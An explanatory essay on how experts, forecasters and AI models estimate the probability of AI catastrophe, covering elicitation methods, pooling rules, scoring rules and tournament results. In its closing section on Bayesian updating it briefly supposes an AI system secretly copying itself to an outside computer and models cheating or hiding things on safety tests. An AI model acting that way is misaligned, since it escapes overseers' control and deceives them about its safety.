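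1. What is the lowest plausible probability that it will happen?
2. What is the highest plausible probability?
3. What is your best guess?

The best guess comes last so that it doesn't become an anchor, and the first two questions make people look for reasons they might be wrong. In Morgan's example of such prompting, he asks a colleague for the longest a drive to the airport could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks if it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that ended in a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65.

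The panellists then see everyone's answers under codenames and discuss the differences. The facilitator asks what could make the true value high or low, but doesn't push for agreement, because groups that seek consensus tend to become overconfident. Afterwards, everyone gives a second private estimate.

Discussion can make a panel's average more accurate. Hemming and colleagues give the example of a panel that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the panellists answered 0.5 or less, but the outlier pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

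IDEA's developers refined it in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Hanea and colleagues report that panellists mostly keep their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change, and that discussion usually improves the group's estimate. But they know of no experiment large enough to show whether IDEA is better than its main rivals, such as SHELF, in which the panel tries to agree on a single answer. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost every choice organisers have to make has little empirical support.

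The low and high answers also have no clear meaning for a one-off event. If a panellist gives extinction a credence of 5%, no later observation could show that the "true" credence was between 1% and 10%. Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for the range because it may improve the best guess, though they say nobody has properly tested whether it does. They would leave the range out of later calculations.

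The best guess needs a definition too, since Hemming and colleagues allow it to be a mean, a median or the single most likely value. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 60% probability that the chance of extinction is 0.01%, and a 40% probability that it is 20%. The most likely value is 0.01%, but the panellist's overall probability of extinction is the mean, about 8%. The organisers of a panel on extinction should therefore ask for the mean.

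### Weighting panellists by their answers to test questions

Experts are often overconfident. O'Hagan cites studies in which people gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the true value, but as few as 65% of the ranges did. The statistician Roger Cooke's Classical Model is meant to correct for this by giving more weight to panellists who do well on test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or will soon, but the panellists don't.

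*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains how the scoring works. The panellists give a range for each test question, and the first part of the score measures how well their stated confidence fits the results. Suppose someone gives ten ranges with 90% confidence in each. If that confidence is justified, two or more of the true values will fall outside the ranges 26% of the time, so two misses are no cause for concern. Seven or more misses would happen only about once in 110,000 times. The second part of the score rewards narrow ranges, because someone could avoid misses by making every range enormous.

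A panellist's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and narrowness scores, and anyone whose accuracy is below a cutoff gets no weight. If one panellist scores 0.4 for accuracy and 1.5 for narrowness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5, their products are 0.6 and 0.3, so the first gets two-thirds of the weight. In an example from the magazine Resources, experts predicted how many samples would test positive. Weighting them equally gave a 90% range of 1 to 4,769, while weighting them by performance narrowed it to 60 to 350.

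Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the two were equally good. The gain came from narrower ranges, because the performance-weighted answers were slightly less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones. These comparisons use only test questions, because researchers rarely get to observe the quantities they wanted to know.

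Suitable test questions are hard to find for extinction. Hanea and colleagues say these questions should have the same format as the real question and require the same kind of thinking, since skill at one task may not carry over to another. A panellist who accurately predicts next year's AI benchmark scores has shown knowledge of AI progress, but not of whether people could stop a hostile system.

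Even a perfect set of comparable questions would have to be very large to distinguish between panellists. Suppose one panellist gives 0.1% to each of 20 unrelated disasters, another gives 1% to each, and none of the disasters happens. That result had a 98% probability if the first panellist was right and an 82% probability if the second was, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.2 in favour of the first. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 330 such questions with no disasters.

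### Choosing a pooling rule

Suppose two panellists give extinction probabilities of 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%. For the geometric mean of odds, we first convert the probabilities to odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 9. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives

1 to √(999 × 9), or about 1 to 95,

which is a probability of about 1.04%. Nothing about the two panellists' views has changed, but one rule gives a figure almost five times as high as the other.

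The arithmetic mean is appropriate when the panellists believe rival accounts of the world and the person using their answers thinks each account is equally likely to be right. If control of AI is either easy or hard, and each of two panellists has correctly worked out the risk in one of those cases, the user's credence should be the mean of their answers, 5.05%. One person who was unsure which account was right would average the possible chances in the same way.

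The geometric mean of the panellists' odds makes sense when they agree on the account but misjudge the strength of the evidence. If they are as likely to make the odds ten times too high as ten times too low, their errors tend to cancel when we multiply the odds and take the root. In an arithmetic mean, the high errors would have much more influence than the low ones.

Each rule also has an advantage in consistency. Suppose both panellists learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The geometric mean gives a pooled probability of 3.1% whether they update before or after pooling, while the arithmetic mean gives 12.6% if they update first and 13.8% if they pool first. The difference disappears only if the user also gives more weight to the second panellist, who had thought the evidence more likely.

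The geometric mean of odds does badly when we add up separate causes. Suppose one panellist gives 0.1% to extinction by AI and 10% to extinction by a pathogen, while the other gives 10% to AI and 0.1% to a pathogen. If the two causes can't both be responsible, the panellists agree that the total is 10.1%. The geometric mean gives about 1.04% for each cause, or 2.1% in total. The arithmetic mean gives 5.05% for each, which adds up to the agreed 10.1%. O'Hagan cites a proof that no fixed pooling rule can meet two reasonable standards of consistency at once.

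Many surveys report the median instead. A few absurd answers have little effect on it, but it can hide the views of a large minority or jump when one person changes their answer, as these panels of nine show.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.1%, four at 10% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Four at 0.1%, five at 10% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 10% |
| Five at 0.1%, four at 90% | 40% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
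| Five at 1 in a billion, four at 10% | 4.4% | 0.0004% | 1 in a billion |

In the third panel, four of the nine members think extinction is very likely, yet the median is the same as in the first. A weakness of the geometric mean is that it is sensitive to very small answers. In the fourth panel, replacing 0.1% with 1 in a billion makes the geometric mean about 2,000 times smaller, although people may be unable to tell such tiny probabilities apart. A single answer of zero would make it zero, whatever the other eight answers were.

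Morgan generally prefers not to pool at all and to show the range of answers, because a combined figure may represent nobody's view. The worried and sceptical groups in Karger's 22-person study, for instance, gave AI extinction by 2100 probabilities of 25% and 0.1%. Their arithmetic mean is about 12.6% and their geometric mean of odds 1.8%, and neither group believed anything close to either. O'Hagan asks of any pooled answer, "Whose probability distribution is this?" It can be the credence of a minister who adopts it, but the minister then needs a view on why the panellists disagree. (Evidence theory has its own rules for combining sources, including Dempster's and Yager's.)

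### Pushing the pooled figure toward the extremes

An average can stay too close to the panellists' starting estimate when each of them knows something the others don't. Suppose two people start from a 1% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99, and each finds a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Each now has odds of 10 to 99, or 9.2%, so their average is also 9.2%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the starting odds by 100 and reach about 50%.

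Some forecasters correct for this by *extremising*, or moving the pooled probability further from 50%. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. Squaring the odds turns 60% into 69% and 40% into 31%.

If both panellists got their 9.2% from the same report, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the average needs no correction. Specialists in AI risk read many of the same papers and hear about the same incidents. A Delphi or IDEA panel increases this overlap by circulating everyone's reasons before the final estimates. Extremising those estimates can therefore count the same evidence twice.

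For rare events, extremising can also move the answer the wrong way. Suppose two panellists both start at 1%, and each has a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 9.2%, or odds of 10 to 99. Together, the two pieces of evidence should raise the probability to 50%, but squaring the odds lowers it to 1%. This happens because the formula uses 50% as the starting point, and an estimate of 9.2% would then mean that the evidence pointed to safety. To make the correction properly, an analyst would need to know each panellist's starting point and how much of their evidence overlapped.

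### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried language models instead. In a study published in February 2026 and later revised, Lorenz and Fritz used models for every role in a Delphi panel. Five copies of one model played different characters, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and another acted as the mediator. Lorenz and Fritz mainly used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

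In the tests with known answers, the researchers hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. They did this for three benchmarks, with only one round of estimates. The two main models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents' scores. The correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The panellists' ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

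The researchers also repeated three studies with language models in place of the human experts. In the first, experts had estimated how likely criminals would be to develop malware with the help of AI models of varying ability. Two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5. In the second, on ransomware, the language models gave similar probabilities to the humans but different numbers of attackers and attacks. The third was about how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. For 2050, under strong warming, both language models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

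Panels of language models are easy to question and rerun. When the ransomware panels gave oddly low figures for ransom payments, their written reasoning showed that most panellists had misread an ambiguous question. Clearer wording largely fixed the problem. Adding newer observations to the ice-sheet briefing lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. An organiser could use such a panel to find faults in a questionnaire before sending it to human experts.

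Five characters played by one model are not five independent experts, so close agreement among them may show only that they share a model. In the ransomware study, different characters on the same model gave first answers 2.4 points apart on average, and the mediator's feedback reduced this gap to 0.5. The same character on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart at first and still 4.4 apart after feedback.

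The panels did well on the benchmarks because they had other agents' scores to compare with and knew something about the agents. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation with the true scores became negative on two of the three benchmarks. A panel estimating the probability of extinction would have no scores from other civilisations in its briefing, so the benchmark results don't show that models can make that estimate.

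An average error of 5 percentage points is good for success rates spread between 0 and 100%, but far too large for a rare catastrophe. If the chance of extinction were 0.1%, an estimate of 5% would be off by only 4.9 points but 50 times too high. Agreement with human experts wouldn't show that the models' estimates are accurate either, because the models learned from text that includes people's arguments and guesses about AI risk, and could repeat the same mistakes.

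## Judging estimates before the outcome is known

Someone who gives human extinction by 2100 a probability of 3% will never find out whether that was a good estimate, because they expected survival anyway and nobody could check after an extinction. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, holds forecasters to account by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is not fully satisfactory when the event is the death of everyone. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge such forecasts early, all of which use something observable in place of the outcome.

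### Scoring rules

The quadratic score, also called the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% therefore scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so the same forecast scores 2.30 if the event happens and 0.105 if it doesn't. Lower is better on both scores.

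Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true credence. If someone's credence is *p* and they report *g*, their expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *g*)² + (1 − *p*)*g*² = (*g* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when *g* equals *p*. Other plausible penalties can encourage misreporting. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone with a credence of 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% but only 0.10 for reporting zero.

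### Why rare events starve the scores

Forecasts can't be scored without outcomes, and rare events provide very few informative ones. Suppose Ann gives each of many unrelated disasters a probability of 0.1%, and Ben gives each 1%. The gap between their total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so evidence of 20 to 1 for either forecaster requires a gap of ln 20, about 3. If no disaster happens, it takes about 330 questions to reach that gap in Ann's favour, as with the two panellists who gave these answers. Disasters sometimes happen even if Ann is right, so the average number of questions needed has to allow for them.

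Every disaster that doesn't happen moves the gap by 0.00905 in Ann's favour, and every disaster that does happen moves it by 2.30 in Ben's. If Ann is right, her average gain per question is

(0.999 × 0.00905) − (0.001 × 2.30) = 0.0067,

so it takes about 445 questions on average to build up a gap of 3. If Ben is right, his average gain is 0.0141 and it takes about 213.

Luck can easily upset this. Even if Ann is right, there is a 36% probability of at least one disaster in 445 questions, and one disaster cancels the gain from 254 questions without one. The questions also have to be unrelated, and nobody has a list of 445 unrelated catastrophes. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, many on related topics.

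The Brier score makes the difference between Ann and Ben even harder to see in a tournament that also includes ordinary questions. If none of the 445 disasters happens, Ben's total is only 0.044 worse than Ann's. On a single ordinary question about something that does happen, a forecast of 60% scores 0.07 worse than one of 70%. That one question would therefore affect their ranking more than all 445 disasters combined.

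Measures designed for warning systems, which sound an alarm when a probability passes some threshold, have a different weakness when events are rare. If an event happens in one year out of 1,000, a system that never sounds the alarm is right 99.9% of the time. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) shows that under several popular measures, the best threshold moves towards one at which the system always or never sounds the alarm as events become rarer. The paper proposes measures that compare the share of events a system catches with its rate of false alarms, and these stayed stable in simulations of events with a probability as low as one in a million. They can't be calculated for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the share of events caught would be zero divided by zero.

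### Why a bet on extinction can't reward the winner

Someone who bets on extinction loses money if humanity survives and can't collect if it doesn't. Prizes for accurate forecasts have the same flaw. If a forecaster cares *w* times as much about their Brier score when the event happens as when it doesn't, their best report is

*g* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

When *w* is 1, the forecaster's best report equals their true credence. A score after extinction is worth nothing to anyone, so *w* is 0 and the best report is zero, whatever the forecaster believes.

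The formula also applies to smaller disasters that people would survive. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) study events that could happen at any time, such as wars and volcanic eruptions. Organisers usually score these forecasts as soon as the event occurs, so people who prefer early rewards care more about the outcomes that bring an early score. A forecaster might have a credence of 10%, half of it in the near future, and value an early reward twice as much as a late one. Their *w* is then 1.5, and their best report is 14.3%. Hoga and Lehmann find strong evidence of this behaviour in Metaculus data and conclude that existing forecasts probably exaggerate how soon these events will happen.

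Because a pessimist could not collect on a bet after human extinction, a sceptic can pay the pessimist now, on condition that the pessimist repays more later if humanity survives. Suppose the sceptic pays £100, the repayment is due in ten years, and money otherwise earns 3% a year. A pessimist who is certain of survival would break even by repaying £134, and one with a 10% credence in extinction by repaying £149. But someone who is certain of survival and pays 4.1% interest on their other debts would also agree to repay £149, so the repayment people accept depends on their finances as well as their beliefs. A 1% credence in extinction would raise the break-even repayment by only about £1.

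### Predicting another group's answer

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest *reciprocal scoring*, which scores people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. The organisers choose forecasters with excellent records and divide them at random into two separate teams. Each team predicts the other's median answer, and the organisers reward the predictions that come closest. The teams can get their scores within days, even if the question is about 2100.

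The random division is meant to make this a test of good judgment. Both teams are equally skilled and can read the same public evidence, so a forecaster who studies it carefully and concludes that the risk is 2% has reason to expect that careful people on the other team will also reach about 2%. The way to win is therefore to work out the best answer.

Teams can also win without careful work. If everyone expects the other team to write 1% without thinking, writing 1% without thinking wins. The teams could also agree on a number in advance. Karger and colleagues propose ground rules to make collusion and guessing impractical or unattractive. They advise trusting the scores only if they prove useful in other ways, such as predicting who does well on questions that do resolve. They therefore want to pair each long-run question with a reciprocal one. Earlier research found that the two types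 of accuracy are correlated over short periods, but nobody can yet check this for forecasts about 2100.

Reciprocal scoring rewards knowledge that both teams have, so it discourages forecasters from using anything else. Suppose both teams start at 1%, and one forecaster finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 that nobody on the other team has seen. Their credence should rise to 9.2%, but they would still score best by entering 1%. Reciprocal scoring also doesn't penalize errors that both teams make. If the evidence supports 5% but a fashionable, mistaken argument leads everyone else to 0.5%, a forecaster who correctly enters 5% gets the worst score.

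Readers can also mistake a prediction about a panel's opinion for a prediction about the world. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of a large expert panel, the institute revised its report after an error over a question about a panel's opinion.

### Markets that settle themselves

A *self-resolving market* uses its own final forecast in place of the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market may close at random, with a probability such as 1 in 50. Once it closes, the organisers pay each trader according to how well their forecast matches the final one. The last few traders get a flat fee instead, because hardly anyone came after them whose forecasts could be compared with theirs.

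If the last forecast is *q*, a trader who reported *g* gets a penalty of

−*q* ln *g* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *g*),

which is the logarithmic score that someone with a credence of *q* would expect *g* to receive. Say that Ann's credence is 10%, and she thinks later traders will find evidence that raises the forecast to 25% (with a probability of one in four) or lowers it to 5% (three in four). The average of these is 10%. It has to be, because if Ann expected the evidence to raise her credence on average, she should have raised it already. Her expected penalty is therefore the same as if the organisers were going to score her against the real outcome, and her best report is 10%.

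Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method can reward someone for private evidence. Later traders who see the forecast move may infer that there was a reason and leave it near its new level. But the argument depends on later traders knowing more and reporting honestly, and in a market on extinction they may have seen only more opinions. If they all misread the same evidence, the last forecast will contain the mistake, and a trader who tries to correct it will lose money unless the correction persuades the people who follow. Traders can also avoid the work of forecasting, since those who expect the forecast to stay at 1% do best by leaving it there.

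### Short-run proxy questions

Organisers can still judge forecasts against real outcomes by asking about events in the next few years that seem connected with the catastrophe. Karger and colleagues look for clusters of questions that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with one another, so that every question adds information. For a scenario in which AI disrupts white-collar work by about 2040, experts nominated three early warning signs in 2015. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk.

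Proxy questions can test forecasts of near-term events, but someone still has to judge how those events affect the probability of the catastrophe. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how this risk would change if language models passed certain tests. The institute summarized their answers as a two- to fivefold increase in risk from recent AI capabilities. Most participants expected models to reach one virology milestone only after 2030, but models reached it by April 2025. The participants' estimates of how much that milestone adds to the risk remain unchecked.

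If everyone makes the same mistake about how proxy questions relate to the catastrophe, scoring forecasters on those questions will reward the wrong people. A community that believes high benchmark scores lead to catastrophe will treat whoever predicts the scores best as the best judge of catastrophe, even if the scores have little to do with it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament, which ran from June to October, tested reciprocal and short-run questions alongside forecasts of extinction. Its main results appeared in a journal in 2025.

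The median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by the end of the century was 0.38% among the tournament's 89 superforecasters and 3% among its AI experts. Summaries often mix up the superforecasters and the 80 experts who took part. The Irish Times gives 0.38% as the joint estimate of the superforecasters "and other experts", and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the same tournament for a figure of roughly 3%.

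Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts one last time. The Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. It hoped these two skills would be early signs of reliable long-range judgment.

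#### Why the groups didn't converge

The organisers wanted to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill in a shared estimate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. But hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants. In their paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if people were carefully updating on each other's evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI fit this account, because they made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

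Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also blamed the format. They argued in written threads with teammates they knew only by username. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for a response, and by then had forgotten the details.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts willing to spend months on questions about the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, a panel of typical AI experts might have given a median below 3%.

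#### Good predictors of others gave lower risks

Participants who were better at predicting the others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If reciprocal scoring identifies good judgment, this is evidence for the lower estimates. Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated the others' long-range forecasts.

The link between predicting others' estimates well and giving low estimates could arise even if nobody had better judgment than anyone else. Suppose five people give extinction probabilities of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 30%, and each predicts that the group's median will equal their own estimate. The median is 1%, so their errors are 0.9, 0.7, 0, 4 and 29 percentage points. The three people with the lowest estimates are the best predictors because a probability can't be far below a median of 1% but can be far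 above it. Measuring errors as ratios would remove much of this effect.

#### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened, and the last column shows how many times more probable the experts had thought it than the other group had.

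| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 320,000 tonnes, and the experts' had been 600,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

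Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's forecast, though still no better than extending the trend.

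### Estimates from 2026

Three newer projects give probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranging from under 1% to over 20%. The estimates differ mostly because the projects define catastrophe differently.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who answer questions about AI every month. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, nearly the same scale as the tournament's. Panelists gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists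 and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed 10% of humanity.

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. They asked about 24 types of AI risk over the following five years, and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Assuming organisations and governments took no extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical precautions, they still put five risks above 10%.

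In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models choose their own web searches, read what they find and make new forecasts every week. The dashboard shows the median of four models' answers. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, along with LEAP's overall medians.

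| Who answered | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | | | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | | | 0.38% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | | | 2.1% |
| LEAP experts, overall | Same | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Same | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
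| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Same | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models | Same | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Delphi experts | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | | |

#### Differences that come from the definitions

The Delphi figure for 2030 is about 70 times LEAP's, but it covers much smaller catastrophes. LEAP's figure is for an event that kills 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi study required only 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, less than Hurricane Katrina caused.

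LEAP also asked about smaller disasters, and the answers suggest that the two panels may not disagree much. The median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% probability that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. If we treat these medians as one person's views, the probability of such an event by 2031 is about 16%. That is close to the Delphi panel's figure for a similarly low threshold, even though the same LEAP experts gave a 0.3% probability to the deaths of 10% of humanity by 2030.

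The Delphi numbers are also means, which a few high answers can pull up, whereas LEAP and AIRO report medians. The 24 risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the 18 larger risks were independent and each had a probability of 10%, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but the study makes no such claim.

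#### Differences that remain

LEAP and AIRO both asked about AI directly causing the deaths of at least roughly 10% of humanity, so definitions explain little of the gap between their estimates. The AI models gave 6% by 2050, and the human experts gave 2%. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the experts answered before the Hugging Face hack in July and the models answered after it, in September. The AI figure also depends on which models are included, since their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). A dashboard based on Opus 5 alone would have shown less risk than the human panel. Harford, writing later in September, gives a figure below 5% for 2050, perhaps from a later run.

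Both groups in the tournament answered the same question about extinction, so different definitions don't explain the gap between experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters' 2.1% in 2022 and the LEAP experts' 5% in 2026 came from different types of people, so the increase doesn't show that anyone became more worried.

### What short-run accuracy says about long-run judgment

The tournament's experts were less wrong about AI progress than the superforecasters, and Bayes' rule shows how much this could support their view on extinction. Someone who gives the two groups' views equal weight starts with a credence of 1.7% in extinction by AI. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' view, which raises the weight on that view to 79% and the credence to 2.4%. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts and a credence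 of almost 3%. But the four results largely reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, so the right ratio is probably nearer to 3 than to 65.

Even the 2.4% depends on the assumption that people who are right about the speed of progress are also right about the danger. The tournament gives little support for this, since the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. With only 38 scored questions and small differences in accuracy, the analysis could have missed a modest correlation, but it found no sign of a strong one.

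Short-run questions can't distinguish between two forecasters who give the same answers. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. If both sides give an event the same probability, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the result is not evidence for either side.

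Records of longer forecasts are scarce. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 predictions from the website PredictionBook, of which only 1,369 were for more than five years ahead. The average Brier score was better for these (0.140) than for predictions of less than a year (0.162), probably because the long-term questions were easier. Events also happened less often than people had predicted, especially over long periods. If this pattern holds for very unlikely events, it would be a reason to lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

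Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. An AI catastrophe requires both powerful AI and a failure to control it. A forecaster might therefore underestimate the chance of powerful AI while overestimating the chance of failing to control it, for which nobody has data.

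AI forecasters have not shown that they can make long-term predictions either, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out. The case for trusting AIRO is that in July 2026, according to Epoch AI, a model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test made up of questions from prediction markets and databases such as Yahoo! Finance. But AI forecasters tend to underestimate AI, as humans do. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Some experts see this as one large miss that affects many related questions, and expect forecasts to improve. Others suspect that starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly, which works well elsewhere, works badly for AI.

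The institute is also testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can replay the same position many times, count how often each outcome follows to estimate its probability, and compare that with the forecast. They can also change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. These tests could show whether a model estimates probabilities well in the game, though the game's rules limit what can go wrong, unlike in the real world.

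The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts' view of how fast AI develops, and if he hasn't, it will be only about 1.09 in favour of the superforecasters' view.

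## How new evidence moves and steadies an estimate

Forecasters can revise an estimate before the next tournament questions resolve. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. They watch for a warning sign, such as an AI system secretly copying itself to an outside computer within the next year. They think this sign is 60% likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming and 20% likely otherwise.

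If the sign appears, Bayes' rule triples the odds to 3 to 49, a probability of 5.8%. If the year passes without it, the likelihood ratio is 40/80, or one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 98, a probability of 1.0%.

### Why nobody can expect to become more worried

Before the year starts, the forecaster can work out how likely they are to see the sign. It is (0.02 × 60%) + (0.98 × 20%), or 20.8%. The average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability, is then

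(0.208 × 5.77%) + (0.792 × 1.01%) = 2%,

which is where the forecaster started. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives this rule its name. It holds for any prior and any evidence, and it is why Ann expected the later forecasts in the self-resolving market to average 10%.

The forecaster can still know which way the estimate is more likely to move. It has a 79% chance of falling by 1 percentage point and a 21% chance of rising by 3.8 points, so the expected change is zero.

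The essay gives an example of breaking the rule from witch trials, as described by a confessor named Spee. Fleeing counted as proof that an accused woman was guilty, and so did staying, because the devil was said to have detained her. Someone makes the same mistake about AI if they become more worried when a model fails a safety test and also when it passes, on the grounds that it must be hiding something. A pass can be weak evidence of safety if models sometimes cheat, but it can't be evidence of danger if a failure is too.

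Carlsmith describes a common pattern in which a company releases an impressive new model and many people who weren't worried about AI become much more worried. This makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly, but not if they had, because they could have already included that expectation in their estimate of the risk.

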